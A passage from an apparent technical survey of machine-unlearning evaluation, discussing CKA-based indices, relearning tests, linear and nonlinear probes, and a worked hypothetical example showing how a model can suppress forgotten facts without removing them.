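| Retrained | 0.0 | 72.6 | 0 |
| SCAR | 0.7 | 88.7 | 0.69 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 75.8 | 0.58 |
| EC | 0.0 | 62.0 | 0.29 |
| SalUn | 24.3 | 59.3 | 0.87 |
| Random labels | 19.0 | 44.7 | 0.93 |

Random labelling changed the activations most, as measured by CKA, but left nearly all the information about which images belonged to the forgotten classes intact. SCRUB came closest to the retrained model's CKA but still had an index of 0.58.

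The index is unreliable when the original and retrained models hold almost the same information, because the denominator is then close to 0 and small estimation errors change the result a lot. Extra information in one layer can also cancel missing information in another. With ten forgotten classes, the label records only whether an image belongs to any of them, so a model could keep that distinction and lose the differences between the ten.

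A low index is also not enough to show that a method removed only the targeted knowledge. A network with random weights scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10 and −2.96 on CIFAR-100, because it held less information than the retrained model. A method's results on one task may not carry over to another. COLA, Jeon and colleagues' unlearning method, scored 0.01 when they removed one class of CIFAR-10, but 0.74 when Lee and colleagues removed ten classes of CIFAR-100.

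### Relearning tests

A relearning test fine-tunes the model on a small dataset and plots its accuracy on the forgotten content against the number of training steps. Fast recovery suggests that the model retained the knowledge, but fine-tuning also teaches the model new information. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this its main objection to such tests and recommends that evaluators introduce as little new information as possible.

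On MUSE-News, Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models for 75 steps on part of the forget set, then measured how well they reproduced its articles. The original model scored 56.3. The NPO model went from 0.3 to 41.5, but models unlearned with two other methods ended at 73.2 and 78.9. Those two scores are well above the original model's, so the fine-tuning must have taught some of the text.

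Researchers should therefore also run the same fine-tuning on a retrained model. If the unlearned model rises from 20 to 80 percent and the retrained model from 20 to 45, new learning could account for 25 points of the gain, and the other 35 suggest retained knowledge. *UNO* (2025) used this control on image generators, fine-tuning them on 20 examples for 50 steps. Every unlearned model regained more than the retrained one on CelebA, a dataset of faces, but less on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. These are single runs, but without the control the MNIST recoveries could have looked like evidence of retention.

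Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning data reduces the problem further, and Xiao and colleagues did this in the experiments described earlier. They also compared versions of their methods that had nearly the same accuracy before relearning, because a 20-point rise is hard to compare between models that start at different levels. Their method, MCU, still had an advantage.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the fine-tuning data. *BLUR* (2025) reports more recovery when the data overlap more with the forget set. The overlapping data could be teaching the model the answers again, helping it retrieve knowledge it had kept, or both. Teaching is a less likely explanation in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), where fine-tuning on hazardous biology also brought back forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity, because biology data are very unlikely to contain answers about cybersecurity.

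When fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy on forgotten questions, it may have done so by repairing general damage. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), five epochs on related data raised most methods' accuracy on the forgotten questions from below 40 percent to about 50 percent; guessing would give 35 percent. Accuracy on the retain set also rose. An evaluator should report both gains, because a model that improves equally on everything provides little evidence about the forgotten facts.

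One cause of false negatives can be that the model is too damaged to relearn anything, as in the Yi-6B runs at the highest learning rate. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same pattern among 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Those with large internal changes on general content recovered little because they had collapsed, while two RMU variants with changes mostly limited to the target content regained 27 and 30 percentage points.

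The other cause is strong suppression. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on a version without some of its rules. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn those rules. This delay was already growing while a linear probe could still read the relevant information almost perfectly. The fine-tuning had made the rules steadily less probable, and relearning first had to undo that. The control was a network with random weights, which is much easier to beat than a network trained on the remaining rules because it had to learn the whole grammar.

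### Objections to probes and replies

A probe with enough training data can learn the task itself. If it learns from thousands of labelled compounds that certain name endings go with toxicity, it may succeed on a model that never knew which compounds were toxic. Running the same probe on a retrained model measures the combined effect of this learning and of generally useful features. Both probes need the same architecture, training data and stopping rule. If the evaluator tries 32 layers and reports the best one, they must do the same for the retrained model, because the best of many noisy results tends to be too high.

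A probe may also find information that the model never uses. That may not matter for a privacy request, because anyone with access to the weights can train the same probe. A relearning test better shows whether the model can easily be made to use hazardous knowledge.

If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form. Suppose two neurons have the same sign for toxic compounds and opposite signs for harmless ones, with all four combinations equally common. Each neuron then averages 0 in both groups. The argument behind *LEACE* implies that an ordinary linear probe can do no better than a constant guess here, while a probe that multiplies the two activations is always right. A small neural network probe would catch this case, but no finite set of probes can rule out every encoding.

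These controls need a retrained model, which is rarely available for large language models. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that most evaluations therefore rely on indirect measures. Each of these measures has its own limits.

- *FIT to Forget* (2026) uses synthetic forget and retain sets. Fine-tuning a model on both creates the "original", and fine-tuning it on the retain set alone creates the "retrained" model. Low accuracy before fine-tuning confirmed that the model did not already know the material. But facts from a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts that a model met many times during pretraining.
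- A small model can be retrained in full, as Kaleem did with invented people. The results may not hold for larger models.
- Facts of the same kind that the model could not have learned, such as the properties of compounds first described after its training data ended, show how well a probe can guess. New compounds may differ from old ones in other ways, so the match is imperfect.
- Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference for their index. Zero then means only that the two models retain equal amounts of information.

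### An order of work for evaluators

1. State the claim. It should name the facts, the standard (for example, a model that never saw them) and who might try to recover them.
2. Choose the comparison inputs. They should include forget-set inputs, similar retain-set inputs and ordinary text, in equal numbers, with other facts set aside for testing the probes and relearning.
3. Compute similarity in every layer, separately for each group and for the groups together. Layers that changed more than in copies of the original fine-tuned only on retain data deserve attention first, and a large change on ordinary text suggests collateral damage. Layers with high similarity still need probing.
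4. Run linear and nonlinear probes and a relearning test on the original, the unlearned and the retrained model or its substitute, several times with different random seeds.
5. Report what each result rules out, including how much surviving knowledge the test could have missed.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on 800 invented compounds, half of them toxic, and then wants it to forget 400. Two unlearning methods produce models A and B. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on the other 400 compounds, serves as the retrained model. The claim to test is that an unlearned model contains no more information about the forgotten compounds' toxicity than the retrained model does. The evaluator trains probes on 200 of the forgotten compounds and tests them on the other 200. For relearning, the evaluator fine-tunes each model on the first 200 and tests it on the other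 200.

| Measurement | Original | Retrained | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest CKA with the original, forget and retain sets together | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.9994 | 0.35 |
| Lowest CKA with the original, ordinary text | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.97 |
| Correct answers, retained compounds (%) | 95 | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| Correct answers, forgotten compounds (%) | 95 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Best linear probe (%) | 96 | 61 | 62 | 63 |
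| Best nonlinear probe (%) | 96 | 62 | 62 | 90 |
| Correct answers after relearning (%) | 96 | 60 | 61 | 88 |

Model A's CKA is almost 1, but so is the retrained model's, so the score is no evidence that A kept the facts. The probes and the relearning test also give nearly the same results for both models. These results rule out that A still holds most of the facts in a form that either test can find, but it may still hold some of them. With 200 test compounds per model, the difference between two accuracies has a margin of error of about 10 points. A model that had kept 30 percent of the facts would score only about 10 points above the retrained model on the linear probe, so the test could miss the difference. The evaluator could report that A passed, with at most roughly 30 percent of the facts surviving in linearly readable form, and use more compounds to lower that limit.

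Model B's CKA of 0.35 shows that its layers changed. The much higher score on ordinary text suggests that the change mainly affected inputs about compounds. The linear probe does about as well on Model B as on the retrained model, so an evaluator who stopped there would have accepted the claim. But the nonlinear probe is 28 points ahead of its control. Accuracy after relearning, measured on compounds that were not in the fine-tuning data, is also 28 points ahead of its control. Both differences are well outside the margin of error. The claim is therefore false, because Model B suppressed the facts without removing them.
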